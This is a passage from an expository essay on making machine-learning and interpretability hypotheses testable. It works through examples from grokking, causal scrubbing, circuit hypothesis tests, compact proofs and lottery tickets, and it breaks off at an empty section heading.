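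In 2025 Méloux and colleagues reported that several incompatible circuits can fit one behaviour. McCracken and colleagues describe a similar conflict between two explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a list. One group explained the networks with a generalised version of the clock algorithm. A second group trained networks under the same conditions and concluded that they relied on cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that behave alike.

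A good numerical fit may not be enough to decide between rival mechanisms. The clock and pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)|, which averages 2/π and whose square averages 1/2. The best-fitting clock formula therefore explains (2/π)² ÷ (1/2), or 81%, of the variance in output that follows the pizza formula exactly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same figure on artificial data, both when fitting the clock formula to pizza data and when fitting the pizza formula to clock data. Someone who tested only the clock could report 81% and confidently conclude that a pizza model was a clock. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is higher than a pure pizza would allow, but a mixture of the two mechanisms could also produce it.

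To tell the two algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues fitted both formulas to the same network. For the constant-attention network, with one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. They also looked for measurements that would differ between the two algorithms, such as the effect of the distance between inputs. If no available measurement separates two candidates, a researcher can still usefully report what they have in common. In modular addition, for example, the network represents numbers as waves at a few frequencies and adds up scores that peak together only at the correct answer.

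## What makes a hypothesis one that two people could test?

In *Marius' alignment agenda*, Hobbhahn's next step after finding a candidate mechanism is to turn it into a hypothesis. The hypothesis can be about neurons, circuits, training or fine-tuning, as long as two people could agree on a test whose result would count for or against it, and could run that test. Thought experiments could also count, but he notes that a real experiment is often possible in deep learning.

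It is hard to state a hypothesis that two people could test. Suppose a circuit seems to respond to animals, but it also responds to the phrase "cuckoo clock". One researcher concludes that the hypothesis has failed because a clock isn't an animal, while her colleague concludes that it has passed because a cuckoo is a bird. They have the same data but disagree about what the hypothesis meant.

For two people to test the hypothesis that a circuit responds to sentences about animals, they need measurable terms. "Responds" could mean that the circuit's average activation is at least two standard deviations above its average on ordinary text, and "animal" could mean that three readers agree that the sentence refers to one. The hypothesis also needs a scope, such as one named model and English sentences of up to 30 words. Otherwise, its defenders can blame any failed test on the wrong model or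 the wrong kind of text.

A circuit's response to animals is only a correlation, so the hypothesis should also name an intervention and predict the direction and size of its effect. For example, disabling the circuit might lower accuracy on questions about animals by at least 10 points. This prediction needs a baseline, because a 10-point drop means little if disabling a random part of the same size lowers accuracy by 9. The hypothesis also needs a rival explanation that makes different predictions. If the circuit responds to animal words regardless of what they refer to, it should respond to "cuckoo clock" but not to "whatever was barking at the postman", while a circuit that responds to animals themselves should do the reverse. The two researchers must also agree on which result would count as failure, ideally in writing before the run (preregistration).

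Vranješ and Niggemann (2024), in *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research*, express part of this as a formula. The experimenter varies X, holds C fixed and measures Y. The null hypothesis, which usually asserts that there is no effect, and the alternative are

H₀: φ(X, C, Y) = 0  and  Hₐ: φ(X, C, Y) ≠ 0

Here X is whether the circuit is disabled, C is the model and the questions, Y is accuracy, and φ could be the difference in average accuracy. The formula doesn't require a minimum effect or a rival explanation, so with enough questions a researcher would reject H₀ even if accuracy dropped by only 0.1 points, an effect too small to justify calling the circuit an animal circuit.

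### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by rewriting one about feature-selective neurons. These neurons respond much more strongly to inputs that have some feature, such as curves. In the weakest version of the hypothesis, they are "the foundation" of how deep networks function. Nobody can say what a network would look like if this were false, so two people who disagreed about it would be arguing over the meaning of "foundation".

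The next version predicts that if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This is an improvement because the prediction could turn out false. But in a layer of 512 neurons, some will prefer curves by chance, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how many to expect. Selective neurons could also exist without the network using them.

The third version replaces "important" with "necessary" and "function" with test accuracy. It predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower test accuracy, so it makes a causal claim and specifies the experiment. It is still easy to satisfy, because ablating almost any neuron might lower accuracy a little.

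The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. If ablating a neuron with a selectivity of 0.8 lowers accuracy by 4 points, ablating one with a selectivity of 0.4 should lower it by about 2. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on selectivity spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, ablating a combination of neurons that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

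Even this version does not specify a network, a number of seeds or a tolerance for "proportional". Ablation also cannot test whether selective neurons are "necessary", however precise the prediction, because it shows only whether a particular trained network relies on them. That is why Leavitt and Morcos changed the training to find out whether networks need these neurons.

### Rewriting a claim about grokking

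"Weight decay causes grokking" is about as vague as the weakest version above. One person could take it as confirmed because Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some regulariser. Another could reply that those networks only needed more training time. The version below is an illustration with invented thresholds.

*In the one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, doubling weight decay from 0.5 to 1 shortens the median delay before generalisation by at least 30%.*

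| Part | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Scope | This architecture and task, trained on 30% of the sums for 40,000 epochs |
| Measurement | Epochs from the first time training accuracy reaches 99% to the first time test accuracy reaches 95% |
| Intervention | Double the weight decay and change nothing else, with 20 seeds per condition |
| Predicted effect | Median delay at least 30% shorter |
| Baseline | Difference between two groups of 20 seeds that both have a weight decay of 0.5 |
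| Rival explanation | Weight decay slows memorisation and does not bring generalisation forward |
| Failure | Delay less than 10% shorter, or test accuracy reaches 95% no earlier |
| Undecided | Delay 10% to 30% shorter, in which case both people agree to run 20 more seeds per condition |

The rival explanation matters because the delay also shrinks if the network memorises its training set later. Suppose that at the lower weight decay, the network memorises the training set at epoch 1,000 and generalises at epoch 11,000. If doubling the weight decay moves memorisation to epoch 4,500 and leaves generalisation at 11,000, the delay is 35% shorter. The main prediction would hold even though the network learned the general method no sooner. The second failure condition rules this case out.

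The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It covers one task and two values of weight decay, and it doesn't address whether grokking can happen without weight decay. Supporting the broad claim would require several tests like this one.

### Causal scrubbing

Claims about circuits are harder to write down this way because they cover many components at once. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to derive the tests mechanically from the claim.

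The researcher first draws the network's computation as a graph, where each node is a computation and each edge passes a result between nodes. She then draws a simpler graph of the steps she thinks matter, and matches each step to a node in the network. If her hypothesis is right, swapping certain activations should not hurt the network's performance. For example, if a node only checks whether a number is above 3, its activation for a 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for a 7. If the hypothesis treats a node as irrelevant, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation for any other input. The algorithm works back from the output and randomly makes all the permitted kinds of swap at once. It then measures how much performance remains, on a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched network and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels.

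For example, suppose a network receives two numbers from 0 to 7 and answers "yes" if at least one is above 3. One node checks the first number, another checks the second, and the network is always right. A researcher claims that only the first number matters. To test this, scrubbing replaces the second node's activation with its activation on a random input. When the first number is above 3, the answer is still right. Otherwise, it is right half the time, so overall accuracy falls to 75%. With shuffled labels, it would be 62.5%. If we use accuracy in place of loss, the hypothesis recovers only a third of the network's performance, because 75% is a third of the way from 62.5% to 100%.

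Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equally many of each kind, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When they specified the first two heads' inputs, the hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. Specifying the third head's inputs instead gave 84%, and specifying both gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so any missing detail is more likely to lower the score.

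They also tested a common account of induction, the ability to complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" by looking back at the earlier name. The simple account recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% after they allowed information to flow along more paths, such as by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. They revised the hypothesis in response to its score, so the 86% would be more convincing if the same hypothesis did as well on a different model.

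A false hypothesis can still get a perfect score. Suppose the first node in the toy network actually checks whether its number is above 4. The network then wrongly answers "no" when the first number is 4 and the second is 3 or less, so its accuracy is 93.75%. A researcher who claims that the node checks for numbers above 3 will swap the node's activations among inputs whose first number is 4, 5, 6 or 7. The swaps spread the errors over more inputs but don't change the total number of errors, so accuracy stays at 93.75%.

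Chan and colleagues list other limits of the method. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It permits swaps only between inputs that match exactly on the supposed feature, which is awkward for continuous features. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out a component that counteracts the main mechanism.

The score is difficult to interpret. In a comment some months later, one of the authors admitted they had been wrong to think they knew what the numbers meant. They could not say whether a score such as 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. They suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Another commenter reported that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under a hand-written version of the test.

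*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. In earlier experiments, Geiger's group also changed values in the simple algorithm, then checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Such a test would catch the misplaced threshold, because when the second number is low and the first node is given its activation for a 4, the algorithm predicts "yes" but the network outputs "no".

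### Statistical tests of circuits

Causal scrubbing gives a score but no threshold for accepting a hypothesis. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. They treated a circuit as a set of edges connecting the input to the output. One such circuit in the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where any number above 73 makes sense. To run the circuit alone, they replaced all the values entering it from outside with values from a similar sentence, with 1901 in place of 1973.

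The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often, with each ahead 40% to 60% of the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest is statistically independent of the full model's. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assuming these were useless. Removing an edge from the original circuit should then harm performance more than removing most of the added edges.

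| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation, in a toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Who receives the apple in "John gave an apple to", in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

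The hand-built circuits are a control, because their designers knew the right answer. The circuit for later years failed the minimality test by a wide margin, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges without making it less faithful to the model.

An easier test in the same paper compares a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes if its probability of beating a random circuit is significantly above 90%, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. So a circuit can fail every strict test and still be far better than chance, and whether it passes depends on which claim the two people agreed to test.

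The equivalence and independence tests share a weakness in that a circuit passes when the data fail to show a difference. Suppose a circuit outperforms the full model on only 30% of prompts in the long run. It would still pass an exact test at the 5% level about 85% of the time with ten prompts, but only about 10% of the time with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences. The equivalence test also counts wins but ignores their size, so a circuit could pass by doing much better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the rest.

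For both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement values came from similar sentences, but not when the researchers used zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. A testable claim about a circuit therefore also has to specify the replacement values.

### Compact proofs

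Statistical tests use a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how networks work to prove guarantees that cover every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves how accurate a network is, but it requires no understanding of how the network works, and each extra number in the input multiplies the computation by at least 64.

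The explanation is that the network's one attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so with the input 12, 50, 49, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can check only inputs with at most three different numbers and derive a guarantee for all others under worst-case assumptions about order. The table gives the average results over the 151 networks.

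| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the head's attention from its copying, and check the reduced set of inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use more of the explanation of each part | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 points. The proof assumes that anything the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. A proof based on a false explanation is therefore still valid, but its guarantee will be weak. The method suits the two-person criterion well because two researchers who disagree about whether an explanation is illuminating can run the same program and compare the guarantee and the computation it required. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the guarantee as a measure of accuracy and the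 length of the proof as a measure of simplicity, and notes that the method works for causal explanations however researchers found them.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. A network might have ten components that each contribute an error of up to 0.3 to a wrong answer's score, when the correct answer leads by 2. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and usually total about 1 or less, so the network is nearly always right. But a proof has to allow for a total of 3, so it cannot guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues saw guarantees become worthless for this reason in single-layer, single-head networks, and large models have thousands of components.

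### Representations or cosets?

Two precise hypotheses can still be difficult to tell apart. The previous section mentioned an example, the two conflicting explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a list.

The rearrangements of three cards form a group, which is a set of actions that one can combine and undo. There are six, including leaving the cards alone, and doing any two in a row gives one of the six. The order matters, since swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first. Modular addition also forms a group, but there the order makes no difference. The networks receive two members of a group and have to output their combination.

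Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks in terms of representations, which assign a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each action so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two actions. They examined the weights and outputs of networks with different architectures, trained on various groups, and used ablations to check their explanation. They concluded that the networks consistently learned an algorithm of this kind, but that each network learned an arbitrary set of representations in an arbitrary order.

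*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the rival explanation. In the card example, the two rearrangements that move the first card to the second place form a coset. A network could use cosets by chaining simple facts. For example, if one rearrangement moves the first card to the second place, and the next moves whatever is in the second place to the third, together they move the first card to the third place.

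We can score each candidate answer by the number of cards that it sends to the right place. The correct answer gets 3, three of the others get 1, and the remaining two get 0. A representation can produce exactly the same scores. Let P(*a*) be a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if *a* moves the card in place *j* to place *i*, and zeros elsewhere. If *b* comes first and *a* second, the score of a candidate *c* is

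trace( P(*a*) P(*b*) P(*c*)⁻¹ )

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The diagonal has a 1 for each card that *c* sends to the right place, so the scores are again 3, 1 and 0. Each entry of P(*a*) is also a test for membership of a coset. For example, the entry in row 2 and column 1 is 1 exactly when the first card goes to the second place.

In this example, the two explanations predict the same outputs, and a probe that detects one will also detect the other. To separate them, the researchers would have to make a more specific prediction about individual neurons. An input can contribute only two different values if the neuron depends only on whether that input belongs to a particular coset, but up to six if the neuron uses an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries. Two people could agree on a tolerance for noise and count the values.

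Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, introduced another description, the "ρ-set circuit", and used compact proofs to check their understanding. Anyone can compare the competing explanations by turning each into a proof and measuring how much accuracy it guarantees and how much computation it takes to check. Ablations can show that a network depends on a structure that both accounts describe, which supports both without ruling out either. A good guarantee shows that an explanation covers enough of the computation to account for the network's accuracy, but another explanation might do as well. A poor guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a clever enough proof.

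### Does the prediction have to be a number?

Hobbhahn accepted hypotheses stated in words. Simon and colleagues ask for more than that. They want a theory to predict the values of aggregate measurements, as 2/η predicts the value at which sharpness levels off. Leavitt and Morcos also tend to favor quantifiable hypotheses and warn that a hypothesis that is impossible to quantify may also be impossible to falsify, though they accept that some methods are hard to quantify.

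The best reason to predict numbers is that numerical predictions are harder to get right by luck. Suppose a rival explanation predicts that an intervention will change accuracy by between −10 and +10 points, with all values equally likely. If our hypothesis predicts a fall, that prediction has a 50% chance of being correct even when the rival is true, so a correct result only doubles the odds in favour of our hypothesis. If it predicts a fall of 4 to 6 points, the chance is 10%, and a correct result multiplies the odds by ten.

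A hypothesis only needs to predict the direction of an effect when its rivals predict the opposite outcome. The random-label experiment was informative without a formula because the main question was whether training would fail. Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. The clock formula fits pizza networks fairly well, although they use a different algorithm, and one of the inventors of causal scrubbing wasn't sure what its percentages meant.

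Vranješ and Niggemann classify hypotheses differently. They call a hypothesis qualitative if it only claims that one method is better than another, and quantitative if it defines a measurable relationship, often in terms of a specific metric. Even their qualitative hypotheses require measurement, which seems like the right minimum. Simon and colleagues' standard is reasonable for quantities like sharpness, where a theory supplies the number. For most claims about circuits, no theory does, and a threshold such as the 30% in the grokking example is a decision about how large an effect would be interesting. Researchers should make clear whether their number comes from a theory or is a threshold they chose. If sharpness levelled off at twice the predicted value, the derivation would be wrong, but if the delay fell by only 28%, weight decay would probably still shorten it, and the two people would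 only have to run more seeds.

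## How is a hypothesis tested and refined?

A test that two people can agree on must also separate the hypothesis from its rivals. A test is informative when the hypothesis rules out an outcome that at least one rival allows. If every candidate explanation predicts the same result, getting that result doesn't show which one is right.

In grokking, for example, the overall size of a network's weights, called the weight norm, often falls when the network starts to generalise. Networks may generalise only after weight decay has brought the norm down to a suitable value. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the causation could also run the other way, because a network that has found a general method may be able to shrink its weights without losing accuracy. Both explanations predict a falling norm and rising test accuracy, so plotting the norm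 against accuracy can't show which is right.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, using between 30% and 65% of the possible sums. Whatever the share, the weight norm at generalisation averaged between 54.8 and 56.4, which looked like a threshold. To test this, they rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen value. If networks had to reach a norm of about 55, a network held 15% above that value should never generalise. Networks generalised at every norm from 15% below that value to 15% above it, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. A researcher who stopped training too early would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

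### Refining and patching

When a prediction fails, a researcher can reject the hypothesis, narrow its scope, or add an assumption that explains the failure away. She should first check the test, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions, such as that training ran for long enough. But there is always some assumption to blame, which makes it easy to protect a favourite hypothesis.

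In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that scientists should add an assumption to a theory only if it makes the theory more open to refutation. In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Both assumptions were refinements in Popper's sense, because telescope observations could have shown either to be wrong. Exempting Uranus from Newton's theory would have been a patch, because it would have made the theory harder to refute.

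The researcher can write down a result that the revised hypothesis rules out in a setting nobody has tried. If she can't think of one, she has probably only patched the old hypothesis. For instance, someone defending the prime-number theory of generalisation could say that it applies only to networks whose weights nobody has rescaled, but this predicts nothing new.

Truong and colleagues improved the hypothesis by replacing the threshold with the claim that the norm controls how quickly grokking happens, and that the delay grows exponentially with the norm. The same exponential rate fitted four moduli. An attention model without normalisation also showed an exponential delay, but at about twice the rate. The law did not fully carry over to sparse parity, a task where the network must work out whether a few particular bits of its input contain an odd number of ones.

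They also narrowed the claim to networks in which the size of the weights determines the size of the outputs. Layer normalisation breaks this link, so the law should weaken in networks that use it, and they found that it changed. Narrowing a claim is easier to defend when others can test the reason for the boundary.

### Two predictions from circuit efficiency

Most explanations of grokking account for behaviours that researchers had already seen. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also predicted two that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

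"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that a network can fit its training examples with either memorising circuits or generalising ones, such as the wave-based method for modular addition. One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives the correct answer the same score with a smaller weight norm. The training loss falls as that score rises, and weight decay penalises large weights, so training should eventually favour the more efficient circuit. If the memorising circuit is quicker to learn but less efficient, the network memorises first and generalises later.

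They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, one that is right on all examples and one that is right only on the training examples. Training adjusts the strengths of the tables, *w*_G and *w*_M. The two tables give the same answers on the training examples, so the classification loss depends only on *w*_G + *w*_M. The weight decay penalty is proportional to

*w*_G^(2/κ) · *P*_G² + *w*_M^(2/κ) · *P*_M²

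where *P*_G and *P*_M are the norms that the circuits need at a strength of 1, and κ describes how fast a circuit's output grows when its weights are scaled up. For κ below 2, the penalty for a given total strength is lowest when

*w*_G / *w*_M = (*P*_M / *P*_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation uses κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit that needs twice the norm of the generalising one, so the generalising circuit ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong. For κ of 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely. The simulated network grokked when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. Test loss stayed high when the generalising circuit was less efficient, and fell immediately when the two circuits learned at the same speed.

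The new predictions come from asking how efficiency depends on the number of training examples, *D*. A generalising circuit already handles any example that someone adds, so its norm shouldn't change. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, so it needs a larger norm as *D* grows. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient:

*P*_M(*D*_crit) = *P*_G

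In an invented example, the generalising circuit has a squared norm of 2,000 and the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 2 per example. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical size. The memorising circuit needs four times the squared norm of the generalising circuit at 4,000 examples, and a quarter of it at 250. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not change the critical size.

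The first prediction was "ungrokking". If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, it should return to memorising and stop generalising. Networks often forget an old task when they train on new data, but ungrokking should occur when researchers only remove examples and the network already gets the remaining ones right. The account also predicts that final test accuracy will change sharply around the critical size, and that the strength of weight decay will not affect where this change occurs.

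Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training them on small subsets. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, but when the subset was smaller than a threshold size, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero, an effect called ungrokking. The curves of this accuracy against subset size nearly overlapped for different strengths of weight decay. Networks also ungrokked on other arithmetic and group tasks, and for most of these tasks the threshold didn't depend on weight decay.

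"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested its assumption about efficiency separately. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and they needed a larger norm to reach the same score as the dataset grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on the general method did not. This test matters because ungrokking alone could have had some other cause.

The second prediction, "semi-grokking", was that a network trained near the critical dataset size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. The theory also allowed a network to end up with only one circuit, so a failure to find semi-grokking would not have refuted the theory. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and one of these ended with 83% test accuracy. But some of these states may be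 temporary. A network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs before reaching 100%, and the researchers guessed that many of the others would also generalise fully with more training.

One result fits the theory poorly. If the critical size depended only on efficiency, networks should reach the same mixture of circuits whether they start from random parameters or from a grokked solution. Yet ungrokking networks ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a semi-grokking network needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. This refinement would be useful if someone could measure the efficiency of a given network's circuits and predict its threshold from that.

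### Grokking without weight decay

The circuit efficiency hypothesis, as Varma and colleagues stated it, relies on weight decay to explain grokking, but networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that gradient descent itself might mildly favour efficient circuits. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they already knew about the slowdown when they made the suggestion, so testing it requires a new prediction.

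*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific reason why grokking often fails without weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which doesn't change its answers. The scores keep growing until rounding errors interfere. To compute the loss, the computer adds up exponentials of the scores, and in 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct answer's score exceeds all the others by more than about 16, the calculated loss becomes zero and the correct answer no longer provides a gradient.

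If rounding errors cause learning to stop, more precise arithmetic should let it continue for longer. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same problem appears only at a lead of about 36. Prieto and colleagues found that networks without weight decay improved further in 64-bit arithmetic and stopped improving earlier in 16-bit. They also replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. The networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose substantially. An explanation based only on a need for smaller weights would not predict either result.

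Prieto and colleagues' findings show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but they don't overturn the predictions that Varma and colleagues tested with weight decay. The two accounts address partly different questions. Varma and colleagues' account explains why training would favour a general method over a memorised one, while Prieto and colleagues' account explains why learning can stop before the network finds the general method. Prieto and colleagues also blocked the part of each update that only scales up the scores, which largely removed the delay before generalisation.

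A broader version of the efficiency idea might replace the norm with whatever property training favours. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) used penalties that favour weights with many zeros or low-rank matrices. Networks still grokked, and their ordinary norm sometimes grew. Their theory predicts that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty strength. Halving either should double the delay, if the penalty favours a solution that generalises. In their experiments on modular addition, smaller values of ηβ did give longer delays.

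*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) challenges the idea of a critical dataset size more directly. The researchers used distillation to train a student network on sums modulo 107. The student learned to match both the correct answers and the probabilities given by a teacher network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. With only 20% of the sums, the student generalised even without weight decay, and its norm grew. Without a teacher, networks had not generalised after 30,000 iterations.

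Singh and colleagues say that their experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay. The experiments again show that weight decay isn't necessary, but they are weaker evidence against a critical dataset size, because a teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels don't. The threshold of about 25% that Singh and colleagues report may also depend on how long they trained. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples, only 12% of its dataset, and it reached 100% accuracy after about 18 million epochs.

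Other work has tested how far the account extends. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models have a smaller critical dataset size, so the size depends on both the model and the task. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that grokked and then stopped generalising after roughly ten million steps on the same dataset. These networks had no weight decay, so the original account did not cover them, but a full theory of grokking would have to explain them.

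Researchers still disagree about the cause of grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) starts from the set of parameter values that give a low loss. Adding an example can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, because the parameters must fit that example too. The paper argues that with enough data, the set for the training examples lines up with the set for new examples, and the delay disappears. The circuit efficiency theory also implies that the amount of data matters, so a test to distinguish the two theories would have to use something else, perhaps the finding that the ungrokking threshold barely changes with weight decay.

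### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis has changed more than circuit efficiency has. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked why small networks made by pruning (removing weights from a trained network) are hard to train from scratch. They proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same initial weights, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket.

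To find a ticket, they trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their values before training. They usually repeated this several times, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each round. After roughly seven rounds, 21% were left. In LeNet, a 266,000-weight network trained on handwritten digits, a ticket of this size reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets kept the original accuracy until only a few percent of the weights remained.

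A rival explanation is that pruning finds a good pattern of connections and the initial weights don't matter. Frankle and Carbin tested this by keeping the pattern and drawing new random weights. If this explanation were right, these networks should have trained as well as the winning tickets. But at 21% of the original size, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast and were half a percentage point more accurate. Frankle and Carbin also found winning tickets in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, but in deeper networks the method was sensitive to the learning rate.

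*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu et al., 2019) found that, with the best learning rate, winning tickets did no better than the same pruned networks with new random weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2019) confirmed this. The table gives some of its test accuracies for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10.

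| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, learning rate 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-20, learning rate 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16, learning rate 0.01 | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16, learning rate 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

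At the lower learning rate, the tickets match the full networks, but the full networks perform worse than they could. At the standard rate of 0.1, the tickets score about three points below the full networks and no better than networks with new random weights. On ImageNet, tickets from two larger networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, each scored 2.4 points below the full network and at most 0.3 points above networks with new random weights.

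Frankle and colleagues could have patched the hypothesis by saying that it holds only at low learning rates. Instead, they looked for a difference between the successes and the failures. They made two copies of a network with the same initial weights and trained each on the examples in a different random order. Then they measured the error of networks whose weights lay between those of the two trained copies:

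*W* = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂, with α between 0 and 1

A network counted as stable if the error along this line rose by less than two percentage points above the average error of the two copies. LeNet was stable from the start, but the larger networks were not. Halfway between their copies, the error could be as high as for random guessing. The larger networks became stable if the copies separated after some shared training. ResNet-20 needed 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, while ResNet-50 needed 18 epochs, or 20%.

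Pruned networks showed a similar pattern, and the very sparse ones matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. The researchers then reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than their initial values. With this change, called rewinding, they found small subnetworks that matched the full network where the original method had failed, including for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

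This revision was a refinement by Popper's rule. Under the revised hypothesis, a very sparse network of this kind cannot match the full network while it is unstable, so a single clear exception would count against the hypothesis. It also led to successful tests on larger networks. Frankle and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that copies which separate later end up closer together only because they have less training left. Giving every copy the full number of training steps after separating made no visible difference to stability.

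The revision also weakened the original claim. For larger networks, lucky initial weights are not enough, because the full network has to train for a while before a useful subnetwork appears. Stability may also be a sign of some deeper cause.

Researchers are still studying what the surviving weights need to preserve. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a variant that restarts only the learning rate schedule, without rewinding the weights. Its subtitle, "Sign Is All We Need to Win the Lottery", is a narrower claim, that the important information is whether each weight is positive or negative. Like Frankle and colleagues' work, the paper uses stability to study when pruned networks succeed.

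### The information bottleneck

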